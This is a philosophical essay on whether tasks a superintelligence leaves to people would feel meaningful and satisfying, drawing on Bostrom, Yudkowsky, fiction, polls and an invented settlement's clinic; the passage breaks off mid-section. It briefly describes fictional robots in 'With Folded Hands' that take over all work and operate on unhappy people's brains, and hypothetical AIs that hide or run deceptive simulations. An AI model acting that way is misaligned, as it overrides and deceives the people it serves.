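# Would people find activities reserved for them by a superintelligence meaningful and satisfying?

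## What would be reserved, and what would count as success

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every task. Most writing about superintelligence concerns what could go wrong, such as a system having the wrong goals or the wrong people being in charge of it. A smaller literature is about what people would do if the AI worked and treated them well. Many people get their sense of purpose from being useful, but their effort would be of little use to anyone if a machine could cure, build and teach better than any human.

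One possible remedy is reserved activities, which are tasks or challenges that a superintelligence could do or remove but deliberately leaves to people. Whether people would find them meaningful and satisfying depends on which activities are reserved, what happens when people fail at them, and what "meaningful and satisfying" means, since the phrase can mean at least four different things.

### A world with no practical use for effort

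The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written the most about such a world. His *Superintelligence* (2014) dealt with how advanced AI might end in disaster. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposes instead that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. He calls the result a post-instrumental condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he explained that he set aside obstacles such as controlling the AI and preventing its misuse because somebody should at some point ask what comes afterwards.

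People in a post-instrumental condition would not have everything they want. Bostrom's example is a pair of billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world, and no amount of economic growth will satisfy both. But if AIs do everything better and more cheaply, people who want more can't get it by working, because nobody has a reason to hire them. Bostrom expects close to full unemployment, with some exceptions.

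Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do virtually all paid work, from deep redundancy. Bostrom thinks shallow redundancy is the milder problem, and a fairly superficial one, because people without jobs would still have plenty to do. They could take up sport, cooking or literature, and a culture that taught people how to enjoy leisure could make up for much of what employment now provides.

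Deep redundancy also removes the practical reasons for leisure activities. Someone who runs to stay healthy no longer needs to if tiny robots can condition her body while she sleeps. She also doesn't need to study Portuguese to speak it if an AI can edit her brain so that she knows it by morning. She may still run or study because she enjoys it, but Bostrom worries about how much of a life depends on practical reasons. He compares practical necessities, even paying the rent and brushing one's teeth, to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts together. Some of his replies to this worry rely on purposes that friends and traditions can supply.

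The two kinds of redundancy need not arrive together. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom said that to write a skill straight into a brain, a machine would have to read an enormous number of synapses, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging what was already there or altering the person's character. He thinks this would take a mature superintelligence. Until then, reading and practice remain the best way to learn. So people could lose their jobs well before studying loses its use, and in the meantime nobody would need to reserve learning for them. As redundancy increases, what people can still achieve through effort depends more on the AI holding back.

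### What an AI could leave to people

The idea of an AI that holds back is older than Bostrom's book. Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017), which summarizes the futures in Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, includes a "protector god", a nearly omnipotent AI that intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their own destiny. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists. But people could get a feeling of control from very different activities.

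An AI might leave a real problem unsolved, such as a disease or a leaking dam, that somebody would want gone even if nobody enjoyed working on it. *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends leaving some of these problems alone. Its author guesses that a good future gives people real decisions with real consequences, including the chance to make a mess of things, but probably puts an end to senseless death and no longer lets a brief lapse of judgment ruin a life for good. On this view, the AI would sort problems by how bad and how permanent the harm is, and leave people the milder ones. But people may want their milder problems solved too. One reader replied that no sane person would refuse to push a button that eliminated cancer forever, however inspiring the fight against it may be, and a patient with a bad knee may feel the same way about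 a button that fixed it.

An invented challenge avoids that drawback, because it doesn't depend on an existing problem. Bostrom's example is golf. Players have no outside need to get a ball into eighteen holes, and they could do it more easily by carrying the ball and dropping it in by hand. They adopt the goal together with a limit on the means, and without the limit there would be no game. In a post-instrumental condition, the limits would have to rule out far more than carrying the ball, since technology would offer a shortcut to almost any goal. Bostrom uses the term "artificial purpose" for a goal that people adopt or create to have something to strive for. People could set such goals for themselves, as golfers do, or the AI could design them.

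Other roles might stay with people because a rule reserves them. For example, a law might allow only humans to sentence criminals, even though an AI would sentence them more fairly. People would keep some roles without such a rule, because others want a human in them. Bostrom told Bi that priests, prostitutes and politicians might keep their work for this reason, even if a machine could do all the same things. If repealing a rule would make everyone promptly switch to the machine, then only the rule was keeping the role human.

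An AI can reserve a task for people in at least two ways, which differ in what it does if they fail. Under abstention, it still does not do the task. Under a backstop, it steps in.

Mountaineering shows how much the choice matters. The *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten discusses a suggestion Bostrom makes almost in passing: zones without rescuing machines, for climbers who think Everest wouldn't count without a real risk of death. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would die, instead of waking up safely in bed as they would with a backstop. The review then considers someone who chose the dangerous zone but, dying in the crevasse, shouts that he regrets it and wants to be saved. If a machine rescues him, the danger was never quite what he signed up for, but if none does, somebody has to defend letting him die. The review raises the possibility of a safe word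 agreed beforehand, then asks whether zones without one should be legal.

The AI can abstain from an activity and still serve as a backstop. Someone who wants people to have real failures but no catastrophes will ask it to intervene only to prevent death or permanent injury.

### Four measures of success

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people who live without ordinary jobs, distinguishes several kinds of wellbeing that could be used to judge whether the arrangement works. In casual conversation, people group these together as "happiness".

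Daily feeling is the balance of pleasant and unpleasant emotion in everyday life. Researchers measure it by asking people how they feel or have recently felt, or by having them recall a day and rate its parts. Overall life satisfaction is a person's judgment of her life by her own standards, measured by how far she agrees with a sentence like "I am satisfied with my life". Felt meaning is the sense that one's life, or something one does, has a point. Psychologists usually measure it as part of eudaimonic wellbeing, a broader quantity that also includes autonomy, self-acceptance and personal growth.

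All of these measures come from asking people. The remaining measure is the meaning a life has regardless of how the person living it feels, which a questionnaire can't capture. Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, recalls William Shanks, a British mathematician who in 1873 calculated pi to 707 digits by hand. He made a mistake at digit 527, so almost 200 of the digits were wrong. If Shanks felt for the rest of his life that the work had been well worth doing, that would settle whether it felt meaningful to him, but not whether the wrong digits gave his life any meaning.

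Philosophers disagree about what would make reserved activities meaningful. According to Hammerton, Thaddeus Metz's theory requires a meaningful life to be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value, and a person whose effort is entirely redundant can't meet that requirement. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating the good might be enough. Some philosophers deny that meaning is anything more than a feeling, and they would not count it as a separate measure of success.

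The measures can give different results for the same people, and unemployment is a well-studied case. People who lose their jobs become less satisfied with their lives, and studies of plant closures and mass layoffs give good reason to think that the job loss is the cause. But in some of the research that Chan and colleagues review, unemployed people feel much the same, averaged over the day, as people with jobs. The proposed explanation is that many people don't enjoy working, and the unemployed have more leisure instead. The finding about daily feeling has less research behind it than the one about life satisfaction. If both findings hold, an official would judge unemployment harmless or seriously harmful depending on whether they tracked only daily feeling or only life satisfaction.

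Reserved activities could show the same split between daily feeling and life satisfaction, or the opposite one. Raising a small child or training for a marathon involves many bad hours, yet people often count such things among the best they have done. So whether reserved activities are satisfying may need separate answers for daily feeling and life satisfaction. Whether they are meaningful may also need two answers, one about whether they feel meaningful and one about whether they have meaning that doesn't depend on feeling. Any of these four answers might also be different after a month than after twenty years.

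### An invented settlement

A single concrete arrangement makes the arguments easier to test. The one that follows is invented, so it isn't evidence for any claim.

Ten thousand people live on a stretch of coast, cared for by a benevolent superintelligence. It grows their food, repairs their houses, and prevents or cures any illness that could kill them. It could also do everything else better than they can, but it reserves three activities for them: running a clinic, holding a boat race, and raising and teaching their children.

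The clinic treats illness that isn't fatal, such as migraines, rashes and bad backs. The superintelligence could cure all of it overnight, but it abstains from this real problem and gives the staff no help. If they get a diagnosis wrong, the patient goes on suffering. If a case becomes life-threatening, the superintelligence takes over. The clinic would become a task with a backstop if the AI also treated anyone the staff had failed to cure within, say, a month. The doctors and nurses would do the same work, but much less would be at stake for the patients.

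The race takes place once a year, in boats that the settlers build themselves. The challenge is invented, since nobody needs to cross the bay and the superintelligence could build a faster hull in an afternoon. The rules allow only hand tools for building and only sails for power. If someone goes overboard and can't get back, the superintelligence rescues them but does nothing to save their place in the race.

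The settlement's rules reserve raising and teaching children for people. Many parents would presumably refuse to use a machine anyway, so the rule matters most for those who wouldn't. It also has a drawback that the boat race lacks. Lederman reports that Bostrom thinks parents who love their children might give up child-rearing, because a machine could teach the children better and would never snap at them. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, another review of *Deep Utopia*, concludes that if an AI nanny really is better for the child, parents who do the job themselves always cause some harm. Lederman isn't convinced, and suspects that the value people get from caring for one another could outweigh doing it worse. The settlement is partly in line with his view, since the superintelligence steps in when a child is in serious danger and otherwise lets parents and teachers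 make their mistakes.

Nobody has deceived the settlers about this. When a nurse spends a week working out what is causing a rash, she and the patient both know that the superintelligence could have told her on the first morning.

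## The argument that people would reject tasks left to them

The clearest argument against reserved activities began as a complaint about the Culture, a fictional utopia in a series of books by the novelist Iain Banks. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its major ships and population centres, and its human citizens live in perfect health for about four hundred years and can have almost anything they ask for. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), Banks writes that the only desire the Culture can't satisfy from within itself is "the urge not to feel useless". It satisfies that desire through a branch called Contact, which studies less advanced civilizations and sometimes interferes in their history to improve it.

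The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Amputation of Destiny*, argues that good works can't give meaning to the lives of the Culture's humans. The Minds don't need their help, yet "the humans need to be needed". He doesn't think people will find meaning in "cute little roles that any Mind could do better in a flash". A reserved activity looks very much like such a role, since a superintelligence could do it better and leaves it to people for their own good.

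### The extra lion

Yudkowsky thinks the Culture, like C. S. Lewis's Narnia, has what he calls "an extra lion". In *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children join the lion Aslan in a war against the White Witch. But Aslan gathers the army before the children arrive, could lead it without them, and defeats the Witch himself. Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense if Lewis had left Aslan out and let the children lead the army.

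Yudkowsky's objection to the Culture would apply even if the Minds behaved perfectly, unlike other critics' complaint that the Minds manipulate people and use them as pawns. He asks whether readers would prefer to have the same lifespan, wealth, freedom and technology without any Minds. He imagines someone protesting that the question is silly because nobody could remove the Minds and keep the technology. He answers that this person has admitted that the Minds are a drawback people accept to get the technology.

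He also doesn't want the Minds to leave victims for humans to save. He says that when people need rescuing, you rescue them as fast as you can and then you're done, so relieving suffering can't give life a lasting purpose. He wants people to have a future of their own to make, and lives good enough that they don't need charity to justify them.

Yudkowsky offers two remedies. People could keep superintelligences off the "playing field" where they live their lives, perhaps by having one that stays in the background. Alternatively, the designers of new human-level minds could give them different emotions so that they don't feel overshadowed. He prefers to let people who are already alive remain the main characters and grow more intelligent at a pace that is good for them, until they become something like Minds themselves.

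He also wants the first superintelligence to be nonsentient if possible, meaning that it has no experiences and isn't a person. This would keep it from replacing people as the main characters, but it could still do everything better than they can, just as a lion that felt nothing could still have defeated the Witch. Nonsentience may therefore help people who dislike being overshadowed, but it helps people who need to be needed only if the machine also holds back.

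One reader of the essay pointed out that out of six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind immediately, and could then make everyone else's efforts superfluous. The AI could forbid this, but it would then be restricting one person's intelligence because others weren't ready for it, which the reader found an odd moral position. Another reader argued that the Culture's humans do need the Minds, because ambitious people have wrecked one human civilization after another and only something like a Mind could stop them. If so, people who got rid of the extra lion would be needed again partly because they were in danger again.

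### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky doesn't set his argument out formally. Applied to reserved activities, it goes roughly like this:

1. People find an activity meaningful only if they believe that somebody needs them to do it.
2. Nobody needs a person to do a task that an AI could do better at once.
3. People will know this about the tasks reserved for them.
4. So they will not find those tasks meaningful.
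5. So the tasks will not satisfy them for long.

"Meaningful" here refers to felt meaning. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still think that reserved activities have a kind of meaning that doesn't depend on how anyone feels.

The claim that felt meaning depends on being needed is the boldest of these. It would be refuted if some people find meaning in doing things they know nobody needs. A defender could instead claim that being needed is one important source of felt meaning among several. That is much easier to believe, but it only implies that reserved activities would lack one source of meaning, and people might get enough from the others.

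The claim that nobody needs a person for the task depends on what the AI will do as well as what it can do. If the AI won't do the task, anyone who wants the result has to get it from a person. A defender of the argument would say that this need isn't genuine, because the AI could end it at any time. The claim also fails when people want something specifically from another human being.

One reader objected to Yudkowsky's essay with an argument from economics. Even if one country is more productive than another at everything, both can gain if the less productive country makes a few things and trades them, so perhaps the Minds would gain by leaving some work to people. Another reader replied with an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets from one unit of resources, and a human can make one widget or one gadget. With one unit each, two Minds can together produce 1,000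 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, whereas a Mind and a human can produce 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Trade with the human makes sense if the human's resources have no other use, but if a second Mind could use them instead, leaving them with the human greatly reduces total output.

People might not know that nobody needs them, for example if the AI hides like Tegmark's "protector god". A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested simulated worlds run by superintelligences, where each person could be a hero to companions with invented memories. The companions would be real digital minds, so their admiration would be real too. Their designers would make them the sort of people who don't resent the deception when they learn of it. But an AI may not have to deceive anyone, because people can know something without thinking about it much. Most people know that hardly anyone will remember them in two hundred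 years, and they still get absorbed in what they are doing.

The final step depends on the unstated assumption that people can't stay satisfied with an activity unless they find it meaningful. People who spent decades contentedly on pursuits they considered pointless would be evidence against it. The assumption might also be true of only one kind of satisfaction. Someone could enjoy most of her days and still say, when asked to judge her life overall, that she had wasted it.

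The five steps leave out part of what bothers Yudkowsky. Someone may be needed for a small task and still feel overshadowed by minds doing far more important things. Lederman describes this fear from the point of view of someone who doesn't expect to be a main character. He calls his own philosophical work a backwater, but he understands enough of what the leading thinkers do to feel part of a joint effort to advance knowledge. He thinks the projects of advanced AIs, however, would be as alien to him as human projects are to a cockroach, a comparison he takes from the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter. An AI could leave people a task with real consequences without relieving this fear.

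### Earlier versions in fiction

Writers of fiction had similar worries long before Banks. Lederman cites Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which the manager of a robot factory promises that within ten years nobody will be poor or have to do degrading work. His engineer, Alquist, answers that there was something good in service and some virtue in toil. Alquist accepts that people would have enough to eat, but he thinks they would lose something by no longer working for one another.

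In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots built to serve people and guard them from harm follow that purpose so strictly that they take over all the work and forbid anything that might cause an injury. If someone remains unhappy, they operate on his brain. At the end the main character sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do. The robots reserve no activities for people, so the story is a case for reserving some.

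Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) comes closer to the present question, because its society does find people work. Machines have replaced most workers, and a small class of managers and engineers runs everything. Most other men have to join the army or a public works corps, nicknamed the Reeks and Wrecks, which does jobs such as mending roads. They have enough to live on but feel useless. Some of them eventually join a revolt and smash the machines, but soon afterwards people are happily putting some of the machines back together.

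Vonnegut's workers are an imperfect example of people rejecting tasks left to them, because they also live alongside engineers who still have important jobs and look down on them. A superintelligence that could do everyone's job would remove that grievance, but we can't tell from the novel how much of the workers' misery comes from it.

Banks gives his characters better work than mending roads, since the civilizations that Contact helps often have serious problems. But he doesn't settle whether that work is enough. The main character of *Consider Phlebas* fights the Culture because he believes it takes away life's meaning, while Banks presents most of its citizens as happy. One of Yudkowsky's readers adds that a few humans in the novels have such good judgment that the Minds greatly respect them. Those few may really be useful, but that does little for everyone else.

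The stories show that "having nothing useful to do" covers very different situations. Williamson's characters are allowed to do almost nothing, Vonnegut's do work that hardly matters, and Banks's help people in real trouble although a machine could do it better. Yudkowsky's argument is meant to apply even to Banks's version. The stories are not evidence about how real people would react, because a novelist can make characters as miserable or content as the plot requires.

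### The worry as a risk of AI

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy calls this worry "ikigai risk", after the Japanese word for a person's purpose in life. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of the harms AI could do, summarizes it as a scenario in which AI becomes better than people at every activity that used to give their lives meaning, including art and research. People survive and are comfortable, but they no longer have a sense of purpose. The survey describes the risks of extinction and enormous suffering separately.

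Grey and Segerie mention two responses. People might find new purposes by working with AI, or somebody might create artificial constraints that keep people relevant. Reserved activities are constraints of this kind. Grey and Segerie then ask whether artificially preserved meaning would be authentic, and whether it would meet people's psychological needs. They leave the question open, but Yudkowsky is sure that it wouldn't, at least for roles handed out to supply meaning.

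In an essay quoted in Hanania's *Humans Were Never in Control*, the journalist Kelsey Piper considers a future that AI has made a hundred or even a thousand times richer. She finds little in it that most people could look forward to, but she doesn't think this is inevitable. She says such powerful AI ought to let people build a world they are eager to live in.

### People who expect contentment

Lederman quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that future jobs may look as "fake" to people today as today's jobs would look to a subsistence farmer, but that the people doing them will find them very important and satisfying. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be meaningless, yet people who buy their food don't feel that way.

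These comparisons are good evidence that people are bad at judging from outside which activities feel meaningful, but they are weaker evidence about reserved activities. A farmer might think that a tax accountant has a fake job, but her clients would be in trouble without her. If a superintelligence could do the accounts in a second, they would no longer depend on her. Neither comparison includes anyone whose work has become unnecessary in this way.

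Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now warns that AI could take over the world, was less confident in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, his interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat (2025). Asked what adult life would be for if AI went well and human work no longer mattered much, he said he expected people to do things that resemble video games, for fun rather than money, as quoted in the online magazine Wisdom of Crowds. He would still want his children to be good and wise, because those qualities are good in themselves, not just useful for getting a job. He warned that he was speaking off the top of his head and wouldn't stand by this as firmly as by his other claims.

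Nick Bostrom, who was also a guest on Douthat's podcast, *Interesting Times*, said that a world without work would require some cultural change but wasn't hard to imagine, because many people already live that way, according to the newsletter The AI Philosopher. He gave the example of young children, who seem to have a good life playing games and inventing things with their friends. He also said that retired people with enough money and good health often have great lives, travelling, playing golf and spending time with their grandchildren.

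The newsletter objects that Bostrom is describing freeloaders. Children can play all day because adults provide their food, water and medicine, and the adults expect them to provide for others later. Retired people already have. The author recalls doing nightly chores as one of thirty new members of a college fraternity, where the new members shunned or mocked anyone who didn't do his share.

The complaint about fairness doesn't apply very well when machines do the work. When a student skipped the dishes, another student had to wash them. If a machine does all the dishes and doesn't mind, nobody has to do more because someone else did less. It would be different if the machine could suffer. But the objection exposes a weakness in Bostrom's examples. A retired nurse can look back on forty years of being useful, and a child can expect to be useful one day. If that is part of what makes their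 leisure enjoyable, their contentment is weak evidence that people who would never be needed at any age would be content too.

Yudkowsky also argues that people value only what they have earned. His example is a video game, which stops being fun within minutes if the player uses cheat codes. This seems right, but it counts against his argument, because a game played without cheat codes can be fun even though nobody needs the player to finish it. Cheat codes remove the challenge, and a superintelligence could leave people plenty of challenges.

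Lederman takes a position between Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's. He agrees that a world in which nobody needs anyone's work would have lost something valuable, since meeting other people's needs makes one's own life go better. But he rejects what he calls hardline pessimism, the view that nothing could make up for the loss. One reason he gives is that most work is bad. His example is Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in China who couldn't find a job that left him time for himself. Luo gave up looking, cycled to Tibet and back, and in 2021 wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice" that became very popular with overworked young people. Lederman also thinks it would be narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because it takes away your chance to be a hero. He expects love, friendship and new works of art to more than compensate for the lost work.

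He still expects people to grieve for it. In the Italian valley where his wife's parents live, the local dialects are dying out, along with their many words for chestnuts and their names for each stretch of the mountain path. The older people feel the loss, but they don't want to go back fifty years to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. If people feel the same way about work, they could miss being needed and still prefer the new world. Yudkowsky's argument implies a worse outcome, in which the activities left to people would stop satisfying them.

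Bostrom's own reply to the loss of purpose has five parts. Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, reports that he calls them "five rings of defence". In *Deep Utopia* they are:

- Hedonic valence: people could feel much more pleasure than they do now.
- Experience texture: their experiences could also be richer, for example in their appreciation of beauty or of physics.
- Autotelic activity: they could stay active by doing things for their own sake.
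- Artificial purpose: they could set themselves goals, such as climbing Everest.
- Sociocultural entanglement: other people and shared traditions could give them reasons to act, as when someone makes a gift by hand for a person she loves.

The replies about pleasure and experience don't require anyone to have a task, so they would help even if Yudkowsky were right about every reserved activity. The replies about autotelic activity and artificial purpose challenge the claim that people must be needed to find an activity meaningful. Sociocultural entanglement could defeat the argument even if that claim is true, because the person receiving the gift may want it from this particular giver, whom no machine can replace.

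### What Americans tell pollsters

A large US poll suggests that most people's views are closer to Yudkowsky's than to Bostrom's. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Bharat Ramamurti published the results in December 2025 in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. As Chan and colleagues word the main finding, 67% said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Younger people and non-voters were the most likely to welcome a world in which people could just pursue their interests, but fewer than 30% of either group did.

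The respondents also preferred a government job guarantee to a universal basic income, which pays people whether or not they work. The same firm got a similar result on March 11, 2026, when it asked 6,594 people how the government should protect Americans from job losses caused by AI. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (Blue Rose Research, 2026) reports that 54% chose "creating good-paying jobs" and 17% chose "providing direct income support".

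ITIF, a technology think tank, responded to the March report with *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), which accuses the firm of using leading questions and false choices to find messages that help Democrats. Its main example is a different question, which made people choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit while eliminating jobs. The question about jobs and income is less loaded but still uneven. It offered a choice between "good-paying" jobs and enough money to meet basic needs, so some people may simply have picked the option that sounded more generous. The 67% figure comes from the earlier poll, which ITIF doesn't discuss. That figure is limited too, because people may think that others need jobs for purpose without feeling that they do themselves.

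There is some evidence of such a gap. Verasight's *Jobs are more livelihood than identity* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey that asked 1,000 US adults how they usually feel about their job. Forty percent said it was just what they do for a living, and 30% said it gave them a sense of identity. Most of the rest weren't working. Identity isn't the same as purpose, and a job someone does only for the money may still make them feel useful. But the answers don't suggest that most workers see their jobs as central to who they are.

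Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026. Nearly 1,000 of them wrote in their own words about what people should do to earn a living and feel a sense of purpose if AI keeps doing more of the work. Many named caring for and connecting with other people, which they thought machines couldn't replace, or skilled trades. Some questioned whether people should have to earn an income at all. Those who named care or trades seem to have been mostly looking for work in which people would still be needed, as Yudkowsky would expect.

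The preference for guaranteed jobs is harder for him to explain. A government that guarantees jobs creates some of them because people need work, and the workers would know that. If most respondents still think such jobs would give people purpose, they don't seem to believe that a job becomes meaningless once people know it was created for their benefit. But Ramamurti means jobs that produce something society wants, and the pollsters didn't ask how people would feel about a job that a machine next to them could do better.

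## Testing whether a reserved task makes a real difference

A job that a machine could do better may still accomplish something, provided the machine doesn't do it. The usual way to measure what someone's effort accomplishes is to compare what happens with it and what would have happened without it. With a superintelligence nearby, the answer also depends on what the superintelligence would do in each case. People's contribution is therefore:

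contribution = V(people act, AI policy) − V(people do not act, AI policy)

V is the value of the outcome, in whatever unit suits the task. The AI policy is the AI's standing rule about the task, such as abstaining or stepping in after a failure. It is the same on both sides of the minus sign.

### What the clinic contributes

Suppose the settlement's clinic sees 500 patients a year, and let V be the number who recover. Under abstention, 400 recover if the staff treat the patients, and 100 recover if they don't, because some rashes and back pain clear up without treatment. The staff therefore contribute 300 recoveries a year.

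Under a full backstop, the AI cures everyone the staff fail to cure. All 500 patients recover whether the staff work or go sailing, so the staff contribute nothing. They may be just as skilled, and end the day just as tired, as under abstention.

If the AI did the work itself, 500 patients would recover each year. Reserving the clinic under abstention therefore means 100 fewer patients recover each year, and the gap shrinks as the staff get better at their jobs.

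| Arrangement | Recoveries if staff work | Recoveries if they don't | Staff's contribution | Recoveries lost by not letting the AI do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 400 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Abstention, better staff | 450 | 100 | 350 | 50 |
| Abstention, perfect staff | 500 | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| Full backstop | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

When the AI abstains, the staff's contribution and the loss to patients always add up to 400, the gap between what the AI could achieve and what would happen if nobody did anything. If training lets the staff cure fifty more people, their contribution rises by fifty and the loss falls by fifty. So the staff and the patients both have reason to want good training, even if they disagree about whether the clinic should exist.

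The staff as a group account for the 300 recoveries. One nurse's contribution is the number of recoveries that wouldn't happen if she alone stayed home, which could be much less than an equal share if her colleagues would treat her patients instead.

V also leaves out what the staff get from the work. If V included the meaning they find in it, the contribution under a full backstop might no longer be zero. But if they find the work meaningful only because it helps patients, there is no meaning to add once the work stops helping patients.

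### The dispute over the baseline

A critic can object that the staff get credit for 300 recoveries only because we hold the AI's policy fixed. The AI could have cured all 500 patients. If we compare the clinic with a world in which it did, 100 fewer patients recover at the clinic, so the staff's contribution is minus 100 and the patients would be better off if the clinic had never opened.

Both sums are correct, but they measure different things. The 300 is the difference between the staff working and not working, given how the AI behaves. The minus 100 is the difference between two policies for the AI. A nurse can choose whether to go to work but not which policy the AI follows, and some people are well because she and her colleagues went. The minus 100 is therefore a better measure of the AI's effect on the patients than of the staff's.

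A defender of Yudkowsky might answer that people don't want to meet a need that somebody has deliberately left unmet for their benefit. But Yudkowsky himself complains in *Amputation of Destiny* that when people in the Culture want something, a Mind provides it and never tells them to work it out for themselves. He also complains that their games, however complicated, lack lasting consequences. An AI that stayed out of the clinic would correct both faults. He would still dislike its reason for staying out if that reason was to give the staff meaning.

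Parents often hold back for their children's benefit. A father who lets his nine-year-old daughter cook dinner could make a better meal in half the time. If he leaves the cooking entirely to her, the family eats what she makes, and she can truthfully say she made dinner. If he is ready to order pizza when her meal goes wrong, less depends on her. Most children know their parents cook better than they do, and many are proud of the meal anyway. But a child who cooks is also practising for a time when she will have to feed herself, whereas the settlement's nurse isn't practising for anything, since the superintelligence will always be there.

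Adults also know that somebody else could do their jobs. If a hospital nurse resigns, the hospital hires another, so she may have contributed little that her replacement wouldn't. Yet hardly anyone concludes that nursing is pointless. The replacement also has to come from somewhere. If the new nurse leaves a care home, the care home is a nurse short, so the first nurse had been freeing someone to work there. A superintelligence could treat the settlement's rashes without neglecting anything else.

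A thought experiment from Lederman avoids this problem. Suppose we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. Lederman says we wouldn't think Fleming's life was any worse, because Fleming relieved enormous suffering on Earth and the alien didn't. The example supports holding the policy fixed, since help counts no less when someone else could have given it but didn't. The case would be closer to the clinic if the alien had known about human infections and kept quiet so that Fleming could have a distinguished career. Most people would then be furious with the alien, but I doubt they would think Fleming had saved nobody.

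A chess player whose opponent deliberately loses hasn't really won, because her moves didn't bring about the result. A player who wins a tournament that the world champion skipped has really beaten her opponents, though she can't claim to be the best in the world. The clinic's staff are in the second player's position if the superintelligence abstains and leaves the work to them. They really help their patients, and they could be content with that while still minding that the superintelligence would do the work better.

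### The harm that real stakes require

The angry reaction to the silent alien points to a moral objection. It would be odd for a benevolent AI to leave some people ill so that others can do work with real consequences. But the staff's work matters to patients only if patients are worse off when it goes badly. Under abstention, 100 people a year stay ill even though the superintelligence could have cured them overnight. With ten thousand settlers, each has roughly a one-in-a-hundred chance per year of being someone the clinic fails to cure. If the clinic employs fifty people, two patients stay ill each year for each member of staff.

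Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Narnia. Lewis never explains why Aslan left for a hundred years and let the White Witch impose permanent winter and tyranny, which Yudkowsky calls "kind of an awful thing to do". It would hardly be better if Aslan had stayed away so that four children could have an adventure.

Yudkowsky warns that relieving suffering can't give life a lasting purpose. His warning would apply to the clinic if one of its doctors found a permanent cure for migraine, because that success would leave the staff with less to do. The AI could keep them busy only by leaving them some other illness that it could have removed.

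Real stakes require only that somebody would suffer if the staff failed. Staff who never failed would contribute 400 recoveries without anyone being harmed. But people usually find a task easy if they never fail at it, and the clinic is supposed to be a challenge. If the work stays hard, some failures are likely, and patients would suffer as a result.

One reply is to reserve only minor problems, as the settlement does by leaving fatal illnesses to the AI. This limits the harm, but it also limits how much the staff can help anyone. Nonfatal illnesses can also be serious. Someone who has had migraines twice a week for thirty years may not consider them a minor problem.

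A partial backstop can limit the harm to each patient without making the work useless. Suppose that, without the AI's help, each patient either recovers after one week or stays ill for all 52 weeks of the year. If the AI abstains, patients spend a total of 5,600 weeks ill with the clinic open and 20,900 with it shut, so the staff spare them 15,300 weeks. If the AI instead treats anyone still ill after four weeks, the totals fall to 800 weeks with the clinic open and 1,700 with it shut, so the staff still spare patients 900 weeks.

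Everyone eventually recovers under this arrangement, so the staff make no difference to the number of recoveries. They do reduce the weeks of illness, but only by a seventeenth as much as they did under abstention. The harm that patients suffer because the AI didn't treat them at once falls to a seventh, so the staff's contribution shrinks proportionally more than the harm does. In exchange, nobody has a treatable illness for more than a month.

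The remaining reply is that the patients might agree to all this. Their consent matters more than the staff's, since they are the ones who stay ill. If any patient can ask the AI for a cure at any time, those who stay with the clinic have little to complain about. But the staff's contribution then falls back towards zero, because if they did nothing, their patients could go to the AI and be cured the same day. The exception is a patient who wants a human healer and would refuse the AI even if the staff did nothing.

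Binding consent would keep the stakes real, but it would also raise a milder version of the problem with the climber in the crevasse. Somebody would have to tell a woman on the third day of a migraine that she agreed to this in January. Small children couldn't agree to it at all. A short time limit seems easier to defend than a binding promise, though it would mean that the staff mostly saved people weeks of illness rather than years.

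### What theories of meaning and achievement require

How much the staff's contribution matters depends on what makes an activity meaningful. According to the philosopher Susan Wolf's influential theory of fitting fulfilment, meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about or with what attracts them (quoted in Scripter, 2026, *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*). On this theory, an activity isn't meaningful if it is worthless or if the person doing it doesn't care about it.

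Under abstention, a nurse who loves relieving pain and does so seems to have everything Wolf requires. A colleague who finds treating rashes tedious doesn't, even if she cures more of them. Under a full backstop, the patients' recovery is still worth caring about, but the nurse no longer does much to bring it about. She might still do something "with" it, for example by comforting patients or practising a craft worthwhile in itself. Whether that would be enough depends on how generously one reads Wolf's formula.

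Bradford (2016), summarizing her book *Achievement* in *Featured Philosop-her*, thinks an achievement is a difficult process, competently carried out, that leads to some product, which needn't have any value. Standing on top of Everest is no use to anyone, but climbing there is an achievement because it is hard, while going by helicopter isn't one. Tying shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. The competence requirement excludes people who struggle towards a goal with no real idea of what they are doing, but it allows for luck, as in the discovery of penicillin.

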